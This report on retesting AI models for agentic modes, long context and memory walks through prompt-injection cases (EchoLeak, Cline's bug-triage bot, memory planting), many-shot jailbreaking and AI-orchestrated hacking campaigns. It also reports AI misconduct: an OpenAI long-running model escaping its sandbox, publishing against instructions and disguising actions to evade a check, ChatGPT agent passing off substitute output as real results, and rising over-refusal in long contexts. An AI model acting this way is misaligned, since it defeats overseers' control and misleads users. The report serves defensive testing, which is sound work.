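Results for one product are also a poor guide to results for another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In later tests of Fable 5.1 with different attackers, coding was the weaker area.

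Gray Swan has also turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for comparing models from different companies. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures in its own system card, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

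PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company sells AI security, which is a reason for caution, but its tasks are closer to those people give an assistant with access to their files.

### From ChatGPT plug-ins to EchoLeak

OpenAI introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023. They connected the model to outside services for tasks such as booking travel and searching documents. One plug-in let it browse the web. OpenAI's testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. The company began with a small group of users and allowed the browser to request pages but not submit forms. These limits reduced the risk but did not remove it, because a page request can itself carry data.

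In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used his own account to demonstrate how an attacker could combine ChatGPT plug-ins. Each plug-in worked as its maker intended, but after one read a web page containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT used another to retrieve his email.

OpenAI switched off web browsing in July 2023 because ChatGPT sometimes displayed the full text of pages in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI restored browsing in September and retired plug-ins in spring 2024.

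The most prominent flaw of 2025 was EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim did not have to open or click anything. Researchers at Aim Security found that they could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and produce a reply that, when it loaded, sent some of that material out.

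Researchers at Aim Security got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and its restrictions on outside links and images. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Security published it in June 2025, and said no customers had been affected.

Researchers found similar flaws in ChatGPT's connectors, which give it access to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that a document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT leak secrets from a user's Drive. The following month another security company, Radware, described an attack through Gmail on ChatGPT's deep research tool. The attack sent the data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have detected the leak on its network. OpenAI fixed both flaws. ChatGPT agent, which could act on websites as well as read them, also had access to connectors.

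In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude's browser extension, in ten days. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not whether criminals are using it or how often it would succeed.

### Attacks by criminals

Criminals have begun to attempt indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. This is evidence that criminals attempted such attacks, but not that anyone lost money. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

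One of the clearest public examples of real damage in 2026 involved Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. According to AgentWiki, an attacker put instructions in the title of a report, used the bot to reach other parts of the project's systems, and stole the credentials for publishing Cline. The attacker then released a malicious version that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without asking them, though it could have installed something much worse.

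The bot met all three conditions because it read text from strangers, could run commands, and had a route to valuable credentials through its environment. A review of only its intended job, sorting fault reports, would have made it look harmless. Anyone assessing a similar tool has to check what a successful attacker could reach from the computer it runs on.

### Better training or less access

Some researchers and companies hope to train models until prompt injection rarely works. During training, Anthropic exposes Claude to simulated web pages containing attacks and rewards it for refusing to follow the injected instructions. The company adds newly discovered attacks to its library so the next model can learn from them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's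 own software. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 on the same new test, without added safeguards, is good evidence that newer models resist more attacks.

Sceptics reply that a model that usually recognises attacks can still miss one, and that attackers also improve. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The coding results support this view, because Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but only 9% of the stronger attacker's.

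The alternative is to restrict what a deceived model can do. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to communicate externally or change something. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. If the limits work, they protect users even from attacks nobody has seen before.

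Limits can fail too. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's controls on links and images, and the attacker who targeted Cline reached credentials beyond the bot's ordinary work. People who have to approve dozens of actions may stop reading them. But engineers can inspect and directly test a rule about where data may go, whereas they cannot list every sentence that might persuade a model.

Restrictions also make assistants less useful. In 2025, researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the task without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads that text but cannot use tools, and ordinary software tracks each piece of data and blocks forbidden uses. On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It cannot stop deceptive text on a web page from making a summary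 misleading.

The evidence favours using both methods, and relying more on the limits where a single successful attack would be serious. For example, Model M's developer could cut off web access as soon as M opens a private file. A user who wanted M to compare a contract with information online would then have to approve each request. The developer would also need to check that the approval screen shows exactly what M is about to send.

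## Testing agentic modes and long-running work

In an agentic mode, a model may take hundreds of actions over several hours while its user does something else. An approval screen protects users only if they read it before the model continues. Before adding an agentic mode, a developer needs to retest how much the model can help an attacker, whether it takes actions that nobody authorised, and what it does when something blocks it.

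### What changes when a model works for hours

Small error rates add up over a long session. If a model gets 99.9% of its actions right and the errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of completing ten actions without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 1,000. These figures are rough because an agent may correct a mistake, or misread its instructions early and spend the rest of the session on the wrong task. Developers should separately count mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, and report them per session as well as per action.

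Longer work also lets a user divide a harmful project into steps that look harmless. Security staff often ask for a scan of their employer's computers, so a criminal's request to scan someone else's can look routine. If testers grade each request separately, they may find nothing wrong with any of them.

In a short test, the model usually has everything it needs, but over several hours it is likely to come across an expired password, a missing file or a rule against the obvious next step. It can then stop and ask, look for a permitted route, or get round the restriction. A test with no obstacles doesn't show which it will do.

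The table shows how Model M's developer could extend its tests.

| What to test | Short test | Longer test |
|---|---|---|
| **Help to attackers** | Make one harmful request and see whether M refuses | Divide a harmful project into ordinary-looking steps across several sessions, and measure how much M completes before a safeguard stops it |
| **Unauthorised actions** | See whether M asks before a single purchase or email | Set a limit at the start of a task lasting hours, then check every action against it |
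| **Behaviour when blocked** | See whether M reports an error | Forbid the obvious route, leave an improper one open, and give M time to find it |

Testers also need versions of these tasks in which M has permission to continue, to check that it does not stop unnecessarily.

### ChatGPT agent: joining existing abilities

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser control with deep research's online investigations. It could also run code in a terminal and read from connected services such as Google Drive. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk.

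A model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, although all the models beat the average human score of 40% |
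| 108 questions on faults in laboratory protocols | The best score of any model tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| 15 virology questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually failed | The agent failed them too |
| 10 biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

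SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the last two tests. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio chose ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. Still, the agent did about as well as o3 where searching added little and better where it had to combine several sources, which is a plausible pattern. SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent could complete several related tasks from a single request, which testing each task separately would not have shown.

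OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model across. It therefore applied the safeguards for a High model without waiting for proof that the model had crossed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised this in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution other developers should adopt. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way the following month, and by August 2026 it was treating the new models for everyday ChatGPT users as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

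The capability tests had several weaknesses that are likely to recur with other agents. During SecureBio's work, the agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of after a long series of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Testers of a live product should therefore record its version and running time, and repeat any test during which either changes.

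Seven outside experts found that the agent came close to expert level on knowledge questions but was weaker at tasks requiring action, possibly because of technical faults. A developer that fixed those faults after launch could make the agent more dangerous without changing the model. In one task, the agent could not install a piece of biology software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real software. A tester who recorded only that the agent had failed the task would have missed this deception.

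In cybersecurity, OpenAI found little difference between the agent and o3, and kept the agent's rating below High. No model completed either of two simulated network attacks unaided or with a rough plan, but all did when testers supplied part of the solution. However, OpenAI ran its main cyber comparisons with the browser switched off to stop models from looking up the answers. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed one of the main abilities the new product had added. Testers could have kept the browser on and written new exercises whose answers were not online.

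### The safeguards added to ChatGPT agent

Once OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology, its safety argument depended on safeguards instead of on the agent being unable to help cause serious harm. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated checks. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the content is safe to show. The checks cover the user's messages, the agent's use of tools and its final answers. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons.

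On difficult prompts from biology experts, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the earlier o4-mini. The classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set. Before launch, the UK's AISI found seven attacks that worked against the safeguards in general, and OpenAI fixed them all.

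OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards, helped people without a background in biology. Participants took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only a search engine and other ordinary resources. The average score on one topic was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other topic 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. This is good evidence against a large benefit within an hour, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

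An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months of persistent questioning that OpenAI's own analysis assumed someone would need to cause severe harm. OpenAI nevertheless cited the quizzes as evidence that people were unlikely to piece together dangerous information over many sessions. A better test would let participants return for several weeks, keep what they had learned and choose their own questions.

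For ordinary use, OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences. It asked before 91% of them, though OpenAI believes faults in the test made this figure too low. If the figure were accurate and the actions independent, the agent would have a 61% chance of skipping confirmation at least once in a session with ten such actions. The agent did better on the most serious actions, asking before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

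The agent did not match all the safety results of the products it combined. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, while Operator running on o3 had refused 98%. It also did worse than that version of Operator on two tests of resistance to prompt injection. An assessor therefore cannot approve a combined product based only on the system cards of its parts.

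At launch, OpenAI switched off the agent's memory, restricted what its terminal could download, and set the browser to pause if the user stopped watching while the agent was logged in to a sensitive site. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these limits, so they belong on the list of launch assumptions.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) continued testing the product after its release. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access during that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business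 day.

### Misuse of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on its user's computer. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that attackers were copying and pasting from chatbots in March 2025. He said they used Claude Code to write code faster after it came out, and that by September one group was using it to carry out much of an attack.

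Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical information with partners, and began developing a classifier and another detection method for this kind of activity.

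In mid-September Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In its summary, Anthropic said that people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

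The attackers had built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences, a cover story much like the one in the August case. Because the instructions concealed the purpose of the work, Claude saw few signs of misuse that its training would have led it to refuse.

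Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and affected organisations. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began work on systems to detect such attacks earlier. The campaign's length helped the attackers, but each additional request also gave Anthropic another chance to notice a pattern. However, a monitor that checks each request separately can make the same mistake every time, so additional requests may barely improve the chance of detection.

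### Doubts about Claude's share of the work

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the figure of 80–90% hard to accept and thought the campaign was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them.

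CyberScoop quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the techniques were already well known and that Anthropic had published nothing defenders could use. Klein replied that the company had shared technical evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks the AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene.

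The percentage depends heavily on what Anthropic counted. In one part of an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time was very high. But the person decided whether the attack would go ahead. Klein also said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. He estimated the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its work.

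This doubt does not much affect the case for new tests. Whether Claude did half the work or nine tenths, the attackers got useful help from a model that would probably have refused an open request to attack a government agency. The campaign also revealed a weakness in capability tests that give a model no human help. Claude's invented results might have made it fail such a test, but a person could keep the attack going by checking them for a few minutes. Model M's developer should therefore run its cyber exercises both with M alone and with a skilled person who reviews M's work at a few fixed points.

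To test the safeguards, the developer could split a simulated attack across several accounts and sessions and give a false but plausible explanation for the requests. It should measure how far the attack gets before anyone intervenes and how many legitimate security workers the monitoring interrupts. A low refusal rate for individual steps might be acceptable if the monitoring reliably stops the whole operation early.

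This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports similar methods in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated attacks instead of only answering questions. These cases show that the 2025 campaign was not an isolated experiment, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such attacks are among all misuse.

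### OpenAI's long-running model

The people directing Claude Code in those cases wanted to cause harm. A long-running agent can also cause trouble while working on a legitimate task, as OpenAI found with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI used the model internally and had not launched it to the public. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

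OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that the model had failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to report the result only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which told participants to publish their results. After about an hour, it found a way out of the sandbox and published its work, so a 30-minute test would have missed the escape. The effect resembled prompt injection because the model put a third party's text ahead of its user's instructions, although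 nobody had planted that text as an attack.

OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so taking away the model's access could not undo the disclosure.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised its actions so that the check would not recognise them. It wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was trying to get round the check. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI concluded that it had to examine where a whole sequence of actions was leading.

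OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and used the failures to build new adversarial tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made its behaviour safer in real use. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to keep following them. It also let users see more of what the model was doing.

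The main new safeguard was a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is evading a user's limit or a safety rule. If it finds one, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This worked within a company whose staff understood the model and its tasks. Members of the public might be more likely to dismiss the warning and let the agent finish, so a developer would need to test how they respond before using the same arrangement in a product.

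### Replaying the failures

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

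Replaying real episodes is a good way to test a repair, because testers know that those situations once led to failures. But OpenAI did not publish the number of episodes or the share of actions caught, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. If OpenAI also used these episodes to design the monitor, success on them would be weak evidence that it would catch failures in new ones. A developer can reduce this problem by saving some episodes for the final test.

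The model may also behave differently on a second run, both by chance and because OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly. If a model repeats an unwanted action half the time, one clean replay means little, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A run without the unwanted action also doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught it. Testers can check this by giving the monitor the record of the original session, in which the misbehaviour occurred.

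The ratings of the missed actions deserve scrutiny too. In one, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to reach computers assigned to other employees. OpenAI could reasonably call the harm low because nothing serious followed. A launch decision should also consider what would have happened if the action had succeeded, since a similar action may succeed for another user.

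### How well tests measure long tasks

Most tests still contain few tasks as long as the work agents now do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged collection of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said the best models had nearly exhausted even this collection. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

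Time horizon estimates can be very uncertain. Understanding AI reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A developer could not have used that estimate to determine whether the model could do a day's work alone.

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If Model M has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, its 80% time horizon would be four hours if *b* were 1, but one hour if *b* were 0.5. A few failures on very easy tasks can make the curve less steep, and so change the estimate for long tasks.

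METR (2026) examined its own assumptions and found that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. An assessor should therefore be wary of a launch argument that depends on a model being unable to work reliably for a particular number of hours.

A time horizon also measures whether a model finishes a task, not whether it behaves acceptably while working on it. OpenAI's model made a real improvement on the benchmark but broke its user's instructions when it reported the result. If testers had graded only the improvement, they would have seen only the benefits of persistence. They also need to grade the record of the model's actions, using rules they set before seeing the result.

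Long tests can cause harm if the model gets out of the test environment. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the model was looking for information that would help it cheat on its test, according to OpenAI. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had seen models from OpenAI and another developer go beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test it was running on simulated networks. Testers therefore have to watch long tests as they run and be able to stop them, because a review afterwards may come too late to prevent harm.

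Cost limits how many such tests a developer can run. If Model M completed 100 day-long sessions without a serious violation, the true share of sessions with one could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Testers can save time by starting some sessions from a saved point shortly before an obstacle, which lets them try many variations. But those sessions leave out the effects of hours of earlier work, including forgotten instructions, so the developer still has to run some sessions from beginning to end.

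## Testing longer context and memory

A longer context window lets a user give a model a whole book or continue one conversation for weeks. A memory feature carries details from one conversation into the next. Both can increase how much a model has read before it receives a request, and safeguards that work in short exchanges can fail as that amount grows.

### Why length can weaken a safeguard

A model's reply depends on everything in its context window, not just the latest message. The model can also learn from that text without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt contains ten English sentences with French translations and an eleventh without one, the model will usually translate the eleventh. Similarly, a model that has made several small concessions in a conversation may keep making them.

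Long inputs may also be unlike most of the training data. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as one reason models behave differently when given long inputs. A long document can imply a harmful aim that no single sentence states, and a model that learned to refuse explicit requests may miss it.

### Many-example prompts

During 2023 the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied a weakness that this growth created. Their prompts contained invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, followed by a new harmful question. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the method did not work at all with five dialogues but worked consistently with 256. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the method to work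 on every model they tried, including GPT-4.

The effect followed a power law. With *n* examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer was *Cn*^(−α) + *K*, where a lower value means the answer is more likely. *C* sets the starting point, α sets how quickly extra examples take effect, and *K* is a floor that more examples cannot lower.

Further safety training raised *C* but left α almost unchanged. If *K* is zero and α is 0.5, training that doubles *C* forces an attacker to use four times as many examples (2^(1/α)). If the developer later quadruples the context window, those examples fit and the training no longer helps.

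Anil and colleagues tried several countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| General safety training | Attackers needed more examples, but the method still worked |
| Training on prompts of this kind, with up to ten examples | The same |
| Adding examples of refusals before the prompt | Success fell from 61% to 54% |
| Adding a written warning before and after the prompt | Success fell from 61% to 2% |

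The last two results come from one category of request, tested with prompts containing 205 examples. The researchers had not yet measured how much the warning would disrupt ordinary use. In a shorter account, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic noted that limiting the context window would prevent the problem entirely, but it did not want users to lose the benefits of longer inputs.

The power law is useful for re-evaluation because testers can measure a change in probability even when the model almost never gives a harmful answer. Model M's developer could measure the trend in the existing 32,000-token window and forecast the probability of a harmful answer at 500,000 tokens. The developer would still have to test the longer window, since the trend might not continue that far.

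*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed safety example at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attack's success rate, both on open-weight models and on models available through an online service. Refusals at the start of the prompt had barely helped in the 2024 study, so the position of the safety text may matter, although the two studies used different models.

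### What newer models do with long inputs

Hadeliya and colleagues gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required tools, along with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

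At 200,000 tokens, Grok could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not necessarily make it more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano also became worse at harmless tasks, so some of its extra refusals may reflect confusion instead of caution. Testers therefore need to measure ability and refusals together. They should also record at what point in a task the model refuses, since in a small share of cases the models began the harmful task before refusing.

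*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. Some versions stated the request outright, while others only implied it through information in separate passages. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

| How the text expressed the harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
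| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Implied by two passages together | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Implied by four passages, with a missing link to infer | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Hiding the aim of a request reduced safety much more than adding text did, and most of the effect of length appeared by 16,000 tokens. A developer that repeats only its explicit test requests in a longer window could therefore get a reassuring result and miss the larger drop in safety caused by hidden aims. Results also varied widely between models. With two passages and 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely 82% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. Giving models more time to reason increased refusals but did not eliminate unsafe answers.

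Longer inputs can also make models less helpful without making them less safe. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions based on a false premise, with up to 512,000 tokens of context. As the context grew, the models did not become more likely to agree with the premise, but they declined to answer more often. Claude Haiku's rate of declining rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000.

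Conversations add another difficulty because the user can keep pressing. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that three open-weight models usually responded safely on the first turn, but the rate of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer exchanges. The study covered only two harmful objectives, so it is better evidence that the decline can happen than of how large it usually is.

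The problem also affects users who mean no harm. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and introduced the possible answers one at a time. Accuracy was up to 30% lower on average than when the models saw all the options at once, and so was their willingness to withhold an answer when every suggestion was wrong. Some models that first declined to choose later accepted right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate.

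### ChatGPT and long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that some of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

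The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant over several months, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI's statement described a general weakness and referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any, so it is not a finding about what caused his death.

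The complaint also criticises OpenAI's testing, alleging that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions that used single prompts, but 73.5% on one that used conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had introduced a conversation-based test because models were scoring almost perfectly on the older one. But OpenAI also deliberately made the new test harder, so conversation length may explain only part of the difference. Testers would have to put the same request early and late in otherwise similar conversations to isolate the effect of length.

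OpenAI soon announced parental controls and began sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. On 3 October it also updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of acceptable responses before and after the update:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
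| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

These gains probably exaggerate the improvement in everyday use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" on a new set of difficult long conversations. Later models did not keep all of the gains. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test, compared with 94.4% for the October model on the same version.

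OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessors on all of the company's mental health tests with simulated users. The score is the share of replies that follow policy, so a conversation with 99 good replies and one dangerous reply at the end would score 99%. An assessor should therefore ask for results by position in the conversation and for the share of conversations with at least one serious failure.

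OpenAI made further changes in May. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. If 50% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

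In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the Raines, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in these lawsuits are also allegations.

### What memory adds

A memory feature saves notes about a user, such as their job, age or preferences, and adds them to the model's context in later conversations. Even when a new chat looks empty to the user, the model may receive months of notes along with the first message. OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

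A test that begins with an empty memory can't show how a model treats someone who has used it for a year. Suppose a user tells Model M in March that their neighbours are poisoning them, and in June asks where to hide a camera. The second request looks ordinary by itself. If M's memory includes the March conversation, M could respond with more care, or it could treat the poisoning as fact and help the user act on it.

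The Raines allege that memory failed their son in both respects. They say ChatGPT used what it stored to deepen his attachment, yet treated each new request as innocent despite the evidence it had accumulated.

OpenAI's changes of May 2026 use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs, to address the second problem. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Testers should check what happens when a summary is wrong, because a false note could make the model treat an ordinary user as dangerous.

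### False memories

Memory also makes prompt injection last longer. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that hostile content could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. According to his Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the instructions made the ChatGPT Mac app continuously send an attacker what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, even in new conversations.

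TechSpot reported that OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report because it considered the problem a "safety" issue, not a security one. He then built a working demonstration, and OpenAI fixed the app in September. Futurism reported that the fix blocked the route for sending data out but did not stop attackers from planting false memories. According to Techzine, Rehberger had also made ChatGPT store a memory that its user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix.

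In February 2025 he demonstrated a similar attack on Google Gemini's long-term memory, according to OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). These were demonstrations by a researcher, not evidence that criminals had used the method. They show why a developer has to test for planted memories separately from data theft, because a false note about a user's health or finances could distort advice for months without any data leaving the system.

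### Flattery and delusions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of it. Memory could make sycophancy worse by giving the model information about what each user wants to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models used more deferential and agreeable language when memory was on, and that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalise more. But the test instructions asked for "personalized and engaging" answers, which may have caused some of the effect. The language comparison also measured style, and a deferential answer can still be correct.

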